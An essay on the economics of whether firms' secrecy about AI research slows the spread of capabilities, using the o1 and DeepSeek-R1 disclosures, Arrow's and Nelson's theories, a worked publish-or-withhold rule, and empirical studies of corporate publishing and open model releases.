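# Do firms' incentives to keep computing research unpublished slow the spread of new capabilities?

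## The claim, and what publishing and diffusion mean

Private firms now do much of the leading research in computing, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), and each firm decides how much of its research to make public. A firm can earn a great deal from a system that does something no other system can, and it often earns more if its rivals do not learn how to build one. Critics argue that this incentive to withhold research slows the spread of new capabilities.

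The argument is fairly recent in AI because firms published their research for a long time. University scientists made many of the early breakthroughs in machine learning. In the mid-2010s, American technology companies hired a good number of them and let them keep publishing papers, as Hemmadi (2024) recounts in *Publish or profit*. Firms began to reconsider publishing after OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and its success showed how much money there was in selling models.

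The claim has three steps, each of which can be true or false:

1. Profit rewards firms for making hard new capabilities.
2. Competition penalises firms for publishing how they made them.
3. Capabilities therefore spread more slowly than they otherwise would.

A capability is something a system can do, as distinct from the method its makers used to achieve it. Publication means making a method public in enough detail for a skilled outsider to reproduce it, whether in a paper, preprint, technical report or blog post. Announcing a capability in a press release or releasing a product does not count as publication here. Diffusion is the spread of a capability, or of the method behind it, from the firm that first had it to others.

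The first two steps could hold and the third still fail if methods reach rivals quickly without being published. Capabilities could also spread slowly for reasons unrelated to secrecy, such as a shortage of computer chips. The conclusion of step three would then be true, but secrecy would not be the cause.

Economists call the forces in the first two steps appropriability and spillovers. Appropriability is the degree to which a firm can keep the profit from its own invention. A spillover is a benefit that one firm's research gives to others who did not pay for it. In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on, and OpenAI used it to build the models behind ChatGPT. This was a very large spillover that benefited nearly everyone, though arguably not Google.

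A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited number of years, and in exchange the inventor must describe it publicly. A firm with a strong patent can therefore publish and still profit. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, says drug makers are in this position, whereas AI companies gain little by disclosing an advance. The AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla says Google patented some aspects of the transformer, but nobody pays Google for it. Both remarks appear in a Chinese news report, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026).

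The other way is the trade secret. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information qualifies if it is not generally known, it is valuable to its holder because the public does not know it, and the holder takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. A firm that publishes a method therefore gives up the trade secret in it. One large exception to the protection, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), is the general knowledge, skill and experience that employees carry to their next job. Even so, inventors may prefer secrecy to patents. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) cites a law article's concern that trade secret law diverts inventors from the patent system, and so from publishing the descriptions that patents require.

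### The layers a firm can disclose

A firm can disclose some things about a system and hold back others. OpenAI did this with o1, a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own) that it announced on 12 September 2024. o1 generates a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers a question, and it far outscored OpenAI's earlier models on hard mathematics. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, and disclosed a good deal more about it.

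| Layer | What it lets an outsider do | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the thing is possible | Pick a research direction and justify spending on it | Yes | Yes |
| The result | Set a target and measure progress against it | Yes | Yes |
| The method | Rebuild the capability, given skill and computing power | Outline only | Yes, in detail |
| Training code | Rerun the method without re-engineering it | No | No |
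| Training data | Repeat the training, or check what went into it | No | No |
| Model weights | Run, alter and study the model without asking its maker | No | Yes |
| Paid access | Use the capability, on the seller's terms | Yes | Yes |

The top two layers gave rivals a lot of information, though they can look trivial. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for success, could teach a model to use its chain of reasoning well. It also reported that performance kept improving with more training and with more time spent on each answer. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's previous model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. Rivals could now see that the approach worked and how much it improved results. A firm can withhold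 even this much. According to Buck's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name "Q*".

The announcement left out nearly everything an engineer would need, including the rewards, the data, the starting model and the failed attempts. DeepSeek supplied much of this for R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with a model of 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). They gave it questions whose answers a program could check and sampled 16 answers to each. They then adjusted the model to favour answers that scored above the average for their group. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Further stages of training produced the final R1, which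 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek reported 79.2% for o1, somewhat above OpenAI's September figure.

DeepSeek also described what had not worked. In early trials, models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed to improve meaningfully. Rewarding each reasoning step separately also failed, partly because nobody could reliably define a step or judge whether it was correct. Knowing about these failures can save other researchers months of work on the same approaches.

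DeepSeek did not release everything, though. Fortune (2025) reported that it outlined its recipe but did not release the full recipe or the datasets. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, began a project to supply the missing pieces. Hugging Face's *Open R1* set out three steps: reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had derived from R1, then reproduce the reinforcement learning, then go all the way from a raw model to a finished one. By late May 2025 the project had completed the first step.

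The R1 paper mostly counts as publication under the definition above. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said that other labs' replication attempts suggested the recipe could work without using OpenAI's outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. However, outsiders cannot repeat DeepSeek's own training run.

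A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, the parameters of the trained model, whether or not its makers published how they trained it. People often call such models "open source", which overstates how open they are. The European Open Source AI Index rates DeepSeek's models as more open than some big-name rivals but too closed for serious auditing or scientific scrutiny, because the training data remain private.

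Paid access discloses the least, but customers still see outputs, which can be used to train a weaker model. This is called distillation. DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its own R1 and trained smaller models on them. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this worked better than R1's own method, large-scale reinforcement learning. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

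This helps to explain why OpenAI showed o1's customers a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the raw text. OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons, along with user experience and the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interprets "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on reasoning it had paid to develop. This interpretation is natural given how well distillation works.

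### Diffusion to whom?

Capabilities spread to at least three groups at very different speeds, and users get them first. Customers could try an early version of o1 in ChatGPT on the day OpenAI announced it, even though the method was secret. Firms have strong reasons to sell. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, some participants argued that AI companies will keep releasing their best models because holding one back is expensive while competitors are trying to win.

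Users rent what they get this way. OpenAI has since withdrawn the early versions of o1 from its programming interface, while anyone who downloaded R1 still has it. Heath (2026) reports that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, fears a future in which two or three companies own the basic resource and everyone else rents it on their terms.

To build the capability themselves, rival developers need both a method and computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less training compute. A rival without a secret method can therefore sometimes match the capability by using more compute. Outsiders can learn more about training compute than about methods. Leading AI companies have stopped reporting how many parameters their frontier models (the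 most capable models at a given date) have, but independent analysts can still estimate training compute, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

Academic researchers want to know why a method works and to build on it, and a subscription is little help with that. R1 shows how disclosure can help them. By September 2025 it had been downloaded 10.9 million times, and Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning in language models might have been influenced by it. But publication would not put universities level with the companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide", in which the rising cost of frontier research shuts out institutions without specialised hardware.

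So step three might be false for users but true for academics, and anyone who asserts it should say which group they mean.

They should also say whether they are measuring the lag or the diffusion delay. The lag is the observed time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it, whatever the cause. The diffusion delay is only the extra time others need because the method went unpublished. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1. Some of those months would have gone on engineering and training anyway, and nobody observed how fast DeepSeek would have moved with OpenAI's recipe. However, four months is too short if the clock should start when OpenAI first had the method, which by Buck's dating was ten months before the announcement.

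If publishing the method would have removed the profit from o1, OpenAI might have built it later, or not at all. That complicates the "otherwise" in step three, which most naturally means a world in which OpenAI builds o1 on the same date and publishes the method. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which publishing can reduce research. When all the competing labs in the model publish their capability findings at once, each lab's research advances its rivals as much as itself, and the labs do much less research. Part of the drop comes from the model's assumption that AI research creates a shared danger, which each lab takes fully into account when all of them publish, so the result does not transfer directly to firms that ignore such dangers. It does show that steps one and three can conflict. Whether firms publish less, whether that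 delays others, and whether it changes how fast anyone makes new capabilities are separate questions.

### The worry and the reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Hemmadi in 2024 that "this tightening has real implications for progress." Hooker said that companies developed text-only language models while they were still publishing freely, and that open models of this kind were not far behind proprietary ones. Models that also handle images and other formats arrived after companies had begun to publish less, and Hooker said the proprietary ones were well ahead. This pattern is consistent with step three, but open models could also have lagged because the technology was newer or because it needed data that only large companies hold, and we cannot tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

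Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, takes the opposite view. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* (2026), Raschka predicted that no company would have technology that no other company has, mainly because researchers keep changing jobs. "I don't think the ideas will be proprietary," Raschka said, adding that budgets and hardware will set companies apart. Buck largely agrees, and doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". But Buck also lists a few secrets that mattered while they lasted, including reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, the method behind o1.

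## How profit rewards research and penalises publishing it

Before there was much of a software industry, economists had explained why firms might do too little research and share too little of what they find. Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) made the argument about basic science, and Kenneth Arrow made a more general one about invention in 1962.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell and easy to copy

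Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treats invention as the production of information, which can cost a great deal to discover but usually costs very little to pass on. Suppose a firm finds a cheaper way to train AI models and tries to sell the method. The first buyer can copy it for almost nothing and sell it to others, so the seller's monopoly ends with the first sale. Even that sale is hard to make, because buyers cannot tell what the method is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay.

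The firm could instead keep the method and use it in its own products. But Arrow argued that the firm may be worse at exploiting the method than others would be, and that any productive use reveals some of it. Employees also carry what they know to other firms, as Raschka pointed out about AI companies.

Once a method exists, society does best if everyone can use it for free, because one firm's use of it doesn't prevent another's. But a firm that expects to give its methods away has no commercial reason to look for them. Firms therefore try to control what they discover, and the more they succeed, the less everyone else can use it. For this reason, Arrow expected a market economy to do too little research and to make too little use of the research it did. He thought the shortage would be worst in basic research, because its main use is in further research, which is the hardest use to charge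 for.

Nelson had reached a similar conclusion about basic science in 1959. Nobody can predict where basic research will lead, so much of its benefit falls outside the firm that paid for it. A firm with many kinds of product is more likely to be able to use a surprising result. Nelson also thought universities and public laboratories were usually better places for basic research than companies, because they were more used to publishing all their results.

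In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his 1959 argument. He had come to think, though, that economists explain too much by "market failure", as if universities existed only because firms do some things badly. He also admitted that he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent the findings of basic research, since many turned out to be patentable. He still thought such patents were bad for progress, because a field moves fastest when many people with competing ideas can work on it.

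The profit from research also depends on what the inventor already earns. For example, if a monopolist earns $100 million a month and would earn $150 million with a new method, inventing it is worth $50 million a month. An inventor from a competitive industry has no monopoly profit to lose, so they would gain the full $150 million if the method were good enough to replace the old ones. Arrow concluded that monopolists have less reason to invent. He set aside the problem of copying in this comparison, and he allowed that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the profit from an invention.

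### A rule for one decision

Suppose a firm has built a capability nobody else has and must decide whether to publish the method. Let V be the extra profit it makes each month from being the only one with the capability. Let Ts be the number of months until rivals have the capability if the method stays secret, and Tp the number if the firm publishes it. Let B be whatever the firm gains from publishing, such as easier recruitment.

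If the firm keeps the method secret, it earns V × Ts. If it publishes, it earns V × Tp, plus B. So publishing pays only if

B > V × (Ts − Tp)

The following numbers are invented. V is $50 million, and rivals would need two months to copy a published method. The two columns differ only in how long the secret would last.

| | Secret lasts 6 months | Secret lasts 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from secrecy | $300 million | $150 million |
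| Profit from publishing, before adding B | $100 million | $100 million |
| B needed to justify publishing | over $200 million | over $50 million |
| Extra wait for rivals under secrecy | 4 months | 1 month |

If B is $100 million, the firm publishes when the secret would last three months and stays silent when it would last six.

The last row, Ts − Tp, is the diffusion delay, so the firm's cost of publishing is that delay multiplied by V. A firm therefore has the strongest reason to hide the methods its rivals would take longest to find for themselves, and it loses little by publishing those they would soon have found anyway.

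Counting papers is therefore a poor way to measure how much secrecy matters. A firm could publish nineteen of every twenty methods it develops and hold back the one that would have saved its rivals half a year.

The rule also helps explain why very profitable AI companies can be secretive even if Raschka and Buck are right that few methods stay secret for long. A firm stays silent if secrecy delays rivals by more than B divided by V. With B at $100 million, that threshold is two months if V is $50 million and three days if V is $1 billion. Firms could therefore have become more secretive after ChatGPT simply because V rose, even if methods leaked as quickly as before.

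A firm can also delay publication. Publishing after t months costs it V × (Ts − Tp − t), which falls to zero once t reaches Ts − Tp. Suppose the secret would last six months, rivals need two months to copy a published method, and the firm publishes after four months. Rivals then have the method after six months, as they would have without the paper. A firm that follows the rule should therefore prefer publishing late to never publishing, provided that publishing still benefits it by then. In practice, the firm does not know Ts, because it cannot see how close its rivals are. By waiting, it can also lose the credit for being first, which is part of B.

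The same arithmetic illustrates Arrow's worry about too little research. Suppose the capability cost $250 million to build. Six months of secrecy would bring in $300 million, more than the cost. If a law forced the firm to publish at once, the firm would get $100 million plus B, or $200 million if B is $100 million, so it would not have started the project. Forced publication shortens the wait for capabilities that firms would build anyway, but it may stop them from building others.

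The rule simplifies real markets. Rivals arrive one at a time, so V shrinks gradually instead of vanishing in month Ts. Some rivals will improve the published method and overtake the firm, which makes publishing costlier than the formula allows. A competitor's improvements also sometimes help the firm that published. The rule assumes that the firm knows V when it decides whether to publish, but for basic research it often has little idea.

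### Evidence from corporate science

In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) examined 800,000 scientific publications by American companies between 1980 and 2015. They found that firms produce more research when their own inventions use it and less when their rivals' inventions use it.

The working-paper version, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, covers 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturers that had at least one patent and had spent money on research and development (R&D). Patents often cite scientific papers. The researchers counted a citation to a firm's paper as internal use if it came from the firm's own patent, and as use by a rival if it came from another company's patent. They weighted rival use by how much the two companies' products overlapped,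 so a citation from a company in an unrelated business counted for little.

Firms with cited papers received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, which fell to 3.1 after weighting. Much of the benefit went to companies that were not close competitors, and such companies do not reduce V.

Patent citations are a rough guide to who learned what from whom, so Arora and colleagues checked them against a 1994 Carnegie Mellon University survey that asked directors of industrial laboratories where their ideas came from. Companies whose patents cited more corporate papers also gave more weight to other firms' research findings in the survey.

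The main analysis compared each firm with itself at other times, controlling for its past R&D spending and patents. When rivals cited a firm's papers 10% more, the firm published about 0.7% fewer papers two years later. It published about 0.7% more when its own patents cited its papers 10% more.

These estimates probably understate the effect of rivals. When a field becomes promising, a firm does more research in it and its rivals cite that research more, so the two rise together even if the rivals' use harms the firm. To get around this, the researchers used R&D tax credits, which vary between American states. A credit makes research cheaper for a firm's rivals, so they patent and cite more whether or not the field has become more promising. With this method, the estimated effect of rivals' citations roughly doubled, to about 1.4% fewer papers for each 10% increase in those citations.

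The average firm published 19 papers a year. It published about a fifth of a paper less for each additional citation by a rival, and about a third of a paper more for each additional citation in its own patents. Two citations in its own patents were therefore enough to offset three by rivals.

Stock market value followed the same pattern. Investors valued a firm's papers more when the firm's own patents used them and less when rivals' patents did. This is some evidence against the idea that firms published mainly to impress regulators, customers or recruits, because citations from rivals should then have raised a firm's value by showing that its research was good.

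The researchers do not claim that their estimates are causal. The tax credits address only half of the problem, and hot fields could still be inflating the estimated benefit of internal use. The credits also make rivals stronger competitors in general, which could discourage a firm from doing research even if no rival read its papers.

A more serious problem for the claim about secrecy is that the study uses papers to measure research. A firm that publishes fewer papers may be hiding its findings or doing less research. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015) examined the years 1980 to 2007 and concluded that large firms were mostly doing less science. If firms had been hiding commercially valuable findings, papers in applied journals should have fallen most, because applied findings are closest to products. Instead, papers fell most in basic research journals and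 in the most influential journals. The premium that companies paid for scientific capability when they bought other firms also shrank, whereas it should have held up if the science had continued in private.

This evidence supports the rule about publishing less strongly than it supports Arrow's prediction that firms do too little research. It does show that firms notice when rivals benefit, which both ideas require. It applies less directly to AI companies, which are competing to do more research. If they publish fewer papers, secrecy is a likelier explanation than it was for manufacturers that were closing their laboratories.

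The two papers also disagree about the cause of the decline. In 2015 Arora and colleagues saw no evidence that firms were finding it harder to keep the benefits of their research. They blamed foreign competition and firms' narrower product ranges, as Nelson's argument would suggest. The 2020 working paper puts more weight on rivals. Over the period, the rate at which patents cited rivals' science rose by about 350%, compared with about 150% for their own firm's science. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), a patent in 1990 was as likely to cite its own firm's research as a rival's, but by 2015 it was twice as likely to cite a rival's.

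Arora and colleagues calculate that these trends could explain up to 40% of the fall in corporate publications. This rough calculation probably overstates the effect, because it multiplies the estimated effect of a 1% rise in citations by the whole percentage rise. The regression is in logarithms, and redoing the calculation in logarithms with the same figures gives a drop in publications of roughly 13%. Rivals' growing use of corporate science looks like one cause of its decline, and perhaps not the largest.

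A remark by Andrew Odlyzko, a researcher at Bell Labs, illustrates the change. Chester Carlson invented xerography in 1937, and Xerox brought it to market in 1950. Outsiders had so little interest in it that Xerox could patent a whole range of related techniques in the years around the launch. When two IBM scientists announced high-temperature superconductivity in 1987, other groups made important discoveries of their own within a few weeks. Those groups would have held patents that IBM needed to make products. In the rule's terms, Tp was a few weeks, and IBM's rivals could do more than catch up.

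### Which language models firms give away

There is less evidence about AI companies, and the best of it concerns models rather than methods. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) examined which of 86 language models their makers had released openly for others to run and modify. Habibi measured quality by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Random guessing scores 25 out of 100.

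Habibi compared each model's score with that of the best open model available at its release. Each 10 points of lead was associated with a fall of 10 to 11 percentage points in the likelihood that the developer would release the model openly. The model's own score made no further difference. This would be expected if V drives the decision, because a developer can earn little by restricting access to an excellent model if customers can download an equally good one.

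For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than other developers to release a model openly when it had the same lead. However, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers. Habibi attributes this to their many other products, which get better when outsiders improve a model. A start-up that sells only its model doesn't get this benefit.

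Habibi modelled this choice mathematically. A firm that opens its model gives up the money it could make from selling access. In return, outsiders improve the model, and the firm uses the improvements in its own applications. Small firms have too few applications for this to be worthwhile, and a firm that owned nearly all the applications would not need outsiders, so firms in between are the most likely to open their models. Large technology companies may well be in between, because language models have so many uses. IBM made more patent filings on generating text than any other firm in Habibi's data, but they covered only about a quarter of the technical categories in which such filings appear.

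Some evidence also suggests that outsiders respond to open models. Meta gave researchers access to its language model LLaMA in February 2023. Habibi compared language-model researchers' activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code, with the activity of programmers on unrelated projects. The researchers' activity increased by 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period. It was already rising somewhat before the release, and Habibi does not make a strong causal claim.

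The result about leads also has weaknesses. It covers only 86 models, and only some of them had benchmark scores. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made most of the best closed models, so it is hard to separate the effect of a large lead from those companies' habits. Strong models do not always stay closed, since DeepSeek released R1's weights even though R1 matched o1. A firm that releases a model's weights has also not necessarily published the method used to make it.

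### Why patents do little for software methods

If the firm had a strong patent, as a drug maker might, publishing would no longer let rivals catch up sooner. Tp could then be at least as long as Ts, so the right-hand side of the rule would be zero or negative, and the firm would publish even if B were tiny.

Arrow explained in 1962 why patents would often fall short of this. If someone discovers that a certain metal resists high heat, a patent might cover uses of that metal. But another inventor who hears the news and tests similar metals has also used the discovery, and no workable patent law could make that inventor pay. The problem is severe for software methods, because a rival that learns the main idea can often write a version different enough to avoid the patent. The owner must also find out who is using the method, which is difficult when rivals train their models in private.

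American courts have also made software harder to patent. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* (2014), the US Supreme Court rejected patents on a computerised way of settling financial trades through a third party. The court held that the scheme was an abstract idea and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. Firms can still obtain software patents, but they cannot be confident that a court will uphold them.

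Firms outside software do not rely on patents much either. Nelson, Wesley Cohen and John Walsh reported in 2000, from the Carnegie Mellon survey of laboratory directors, that firms in most manufacturing industries protected the profit from their inventions by emphasising secrecy and getting to market first, and patents least. Drugs are an exception, and publication patterns fit this. Arora and colleagues observe that corporate research declined least in the life sciences, where patents are strongest, and suggest that this may be because rivals there can do less damage with what they learn.

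The transformer, which earned Google no patent fees, is the best-known warning to AI companies about publishing research. Its value, V, turned out to be enormous, but in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, people could only guess at it. Arrow had already observed that the value of information for further research is especially uncertain, so people are likely to underestimate it.

Even with hindsight, it is hard to say that Google made a mistake by publishing the transformer. Nobody knows how long the design would have stayed secret, or whether another group would have arrived at a similar one within a year. Google also built its own models on the transformer and could use what others learned about it. But a company that watched this happen could reasonably place more value on keeping its next breakthrough secret, and so publish less.

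### Customers, computers and other assets

Rivals who have the method often cannot compete away all of V, although the rule has so far assumed they can. Making money from a method also takes what economists call complementary assets, such as customers, computing power, data and a sales force. Arrow noted that an inventor may be worse placed than others to exploit an invention.

Let s be the share of V that the firm loses once rivals know the method. The rule becomes B > s × V × (Ts − Tp). In the invented example where the secret lasts six months, publishing cost $200 million. If three quarters of the profit comes from customers who will not switch, s is one quarter and publishing costs only $50 million. A shortage of computing power can also lower the cost, by raising Tp rather than reducing s. If rivals have the method but need five months to find enough chips, the diffusion delay falls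 from four months to one, and publishing again costs $50 million.

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), an unusually inventive laboratory of the 1970s, developed the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft made the money from it. Xerox had customers for printers, which were closer to its existing business, but not for personal computers. It earned enough from the laser printer to recover what it had spent on PARC, at least for a time.

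Complementary assets can also push a firm towards secrecy, because they raise V. A month's lead is worth more to a company with a hundred million users than to one with a thousand. Which effect is larger will vary. Large companies' choices about which models to open suggest that both effects matter. Habibi notes that Google has kept its flagship models closed while releasing smaller ones.

When a firm publishes because its rivals lack the computers to use the method, readers learn how the capability works, but the capability itself does not spread much. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) predict that a few established companies will probably dominate the market for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), even if methods are hard to protect, because they control complementary assets, such as infrastructure, that newcomers will depend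 on. They suggest sharing access to such assets as one remedy. They also think the best hope for a lively open-source AI sector may be a "rogue" technology giant that gives models away to hurt the other giants. For such a company, the damage to its competitors would be part of B.

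## Why firms publish some of their research anyway

Companies publish a lot of research even though their rivals can read it. Under the rule above, a firm publishes when its gain from doing so, B, exceeds the profit it gives up, but so far B has been a single invented number. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies of company publishing and sorts the gains into five groups.

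| Motive | What the firm hopes to get | Share of studies discussing it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge | Conversations, collaborations and follow-up work by others | 35.4% |
| Recruitment | Researchers who want to publish, sometimes at lower pay | 33.5% |
| Reputation | Credibility with partners, investors and public funders | 26.8% |
| Patent strategy | Rivals unable to patent what is already public | 20.7% |
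| Sales | Evidence for customers and regulators that a product works | 17.1% |

The percentages measure how often researchers have discussed each motive, not how much it matters to firms. About two thirds of the firm-level studies cover a single industry, typically one that spends heavily on research, such as drugs or chemicals. There is much less evidence on AI companies.

### Hiring researchers

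Researchers use papers to show others, including future employers, what they can do. A company that bans publishing takes this away from its staff and may have to pay them more to make up for it.

In 2004 the economist Scott Stern estimated how much scientists value the freedom to take part in open science. He studied postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared each person's offers. Jobs that gave more of this freedom paid less. The result depends on comparing offers to the same person, because strong candidates can get more money and more freedom at once.

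Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept industry jobs with different rules on publishing. Their answers varied widely. Many hardly cared about publishing, and some considered it a burden. A secretive company could hire these people without paying much extra, but it would be choosing from a weaker pool, because abler scientists tended to care more about publishing. Sauermann and Roach concluded that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

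This conclusion doesn't fit the leading AI companies well, since they have become more secretive and still employ many excellent researchers. They may pay researchers enough to make up for not publishing. If 1,000 researchers each want an extra $100,000 a year to give up publishing, secrecy costs the company $100 million a year. If being the only seller of a capability brings in $50 million a month, as in the earlier example, two extra months of exclusivity a year would cover that cost. As the market grows, the value of a lead can grow much faster than the number of researchers.

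Some researchers do leave, however. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend machine-learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, after seven years at Google. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He wanted security research to be open by default and papers to be free of both publicity and legal hedging, and he thought DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs.

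Carlini's complaint was about security papers, and he did not demand that his new employer, Anthropic, publish how it trains its models. As he understood it, Anthropic publishes safety work but not its model-building work, which it doesn't count as research. He also had other reasons for choosing Anthropic over a university or a new non-profit, including the chance to influence the design of leading models and the ease of leaving if the job went badly. His case is some evidence that a company can lose a prominent researcher by restricting publication, but weak evidence that researchers will force companies to reveal their most valuable methods.

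### Reputation and patents

A company's claims about its technology are more believable when independent reviewers have checked them. Rotolo and colleagues describe start-ups that can attract investors more cheaply with papers than with patents, and drug companies that publish trial results to persuade doctors and regulators. Papers can also help a firm spread its technical standards, which makes other companies' products more compatible with its own.

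AI companies can build much of their reputation without publishing their methods. Customers can try a model for themselves, and investors can look at its test scores and revenue. OpenAI won a great deal of attention for o1 while revealing only an outline of how it worked. Other researchers are harder to impress this way because they want to know what the company did. Companies therefore have more reason to publish to impress researchers than to impress customers, and a good reputation among researchers mostly helps with hiring and collaboration.

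Publishing an idea can also stop a rival from patenting it, since an inventor can't normally patent something that is already public. Lawyers call this defensive publishing. In 1994 the drug company Merck put data on human gene sequences in the public domain so that other companies could not patent them and block its later research on heart disease. Secrecy would not have given Merck the same protection, because another company could have found and patented the sequences.

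A firm that is behind in a race for a patent can also publish to gain time. Its paper adds to what is already known, so the leader must do more work before it can get a patent. But the paper may also contain something the leader needs. Rotolo and colleagues found that researchers had tested this motive less than any of the others, and that much of the work on it was theoretical. It is probably a minor motive in AI, where patents on methods are weak and so a rival's patent is less of a threat.

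### Learning from outsiders

Firms may also publish to learn. Academics tend to share unpublished findings with people who share theirs, so a company that only listens may hear less. Baruffaldi and Poege (2024), in *Like Stars*, tested something close to this with data on 6,846 computer science conferences between 1996 and 2010. Conferences matter more in computer science than in most fields because researchers publish much of their best work there, and usually at least one author must attend to present it.

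The researchers tested whether a firm was more likely to use a paper if it was presented at a conference where the firm took part. They counted a paper as used if one of the firm's patents cited it within five years. For comparison, they used papers from conferences where the firm did not take part, matched by year, subfield, size and quality. The firm was about 0.12 percentage points more likely to cite a paper from a conference where it took part, a large difference given that the average chance was only 0.17%.

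But authors choose their conferences, and they might go where they already know people from a particular firm. Baruffaldi and Poege therefore used airline routes, because authors are more likely to present at a conference if they can fly there directly, and airlines do not choose routes based on which firm will cite which paper. A direct flight raised the chance that a paper was at the firm's conference by about seven percentage points. Using only the variation that came from flights, the researchers found that the effect on citations rose to 0.30 points. They suggest that authors who are put off by a difficult journey may be hard to meet elsewhere, so meeting them is more valuable.

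The effect depended heavily on what the firm did at the conference.

| The firm's part in the conference | Increase in the chance of citing a paper presented there |
|---|---|
| One paper, no sponsorship | 0.01 points (not statistically significant) |
| Sponsorship, no papers | 0.36 points (not statistically significant) |
| Two to four papers, no sponsorship | 0.87 points |
| Five or more papers, no sponsorship | 1.97 points |
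| At least one paper, plus sponsorship | 2.98 points |

Firms that take part more in conferences also cite more conference papers in general, so some of this pattern was to be expected, but the effect grew faster than their general rate of citation. The 50 firms with the most scientists gained nothing measurable from conferences where they presented only one paper. Big, capable firms may learn more everywhere, but that doesn't fully explain the difference.

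The effect was stronger for firms with more scientists, for firms already working on similar research, and for papers whose authors had published more at top conferences. It was weaker for papers with more women among the authors, even after the researchers accounted for the authors' publication records. About 10% of firms supplied roughly 90% of the company papers and sponsorships, so the benefits of openness went mostly to companies that were already well connected.

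Personal contact seems to be part of the explanation. After a firm and an author took part in the same conference, the firm also cited the author's older papers more, although it could have read them beforehand. Firms that both presented at a conference and sponsored it were more likely to collaborate with the authors later and to hire them.

The flights let us estimate what happens when a firm meets more authors, but nothing comparable varied how much the firm published. A company might bring ten papers to a conference because it was already keen to learn about the subject, and that keenness could explain what it learned. The data also leave out employees who attended without presenting. So the study gives fairly convincing evidence that meeting researchers helps firms, but weaker evidence that publishing makes the meetings useful.

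The study also counts papers without measuring what firms left out of them. Google had 75 papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2017, and Baruffaldi and Poege estimate that taking part cost it about $260,000, including staff time, a trivial sum for Google. If 75 papers on less sensitive topics give a company the same access to outside researchers as 75 papers on its best methods, it can learn from those researchers and still keep its most valuable work secret.

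### Selling something else

A company can also publish research or a model because it makes money from a related product. Meta released its LLaMA language models to outsiders while earning nearly all its money elsewhere. In 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of building generative AI into every Meta product and did not expect much near-term revenue from LLaMA itself. Cloud companies have a similar reason, since customers who download a free model may rent computers to run it.

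Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure how far this kind of calculation explains the choices of companies that release open models. They fitted a mathematical model to download data from Hugging Face and the AI models' documentation. In it, each company chooses how open to make its AI model, and outside developers then choose which one to build on. Openness attracts developers but also helps rivals. The company uses what it learns from the developers' work to improve its next AI model, which attracts more developers.

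Jamison and Yu's preliminary estimates put the immediate benefits of openness at less than half of its immediate costs, so they conclude that companies must be releasing models for the sake of later gains. Linux, the free operating system, also grew with the help of outsiders, but they improved the program directly. Developers who adapt an AI model mostly help its maker indirectly, through the data, applications and patterns of use they produce.

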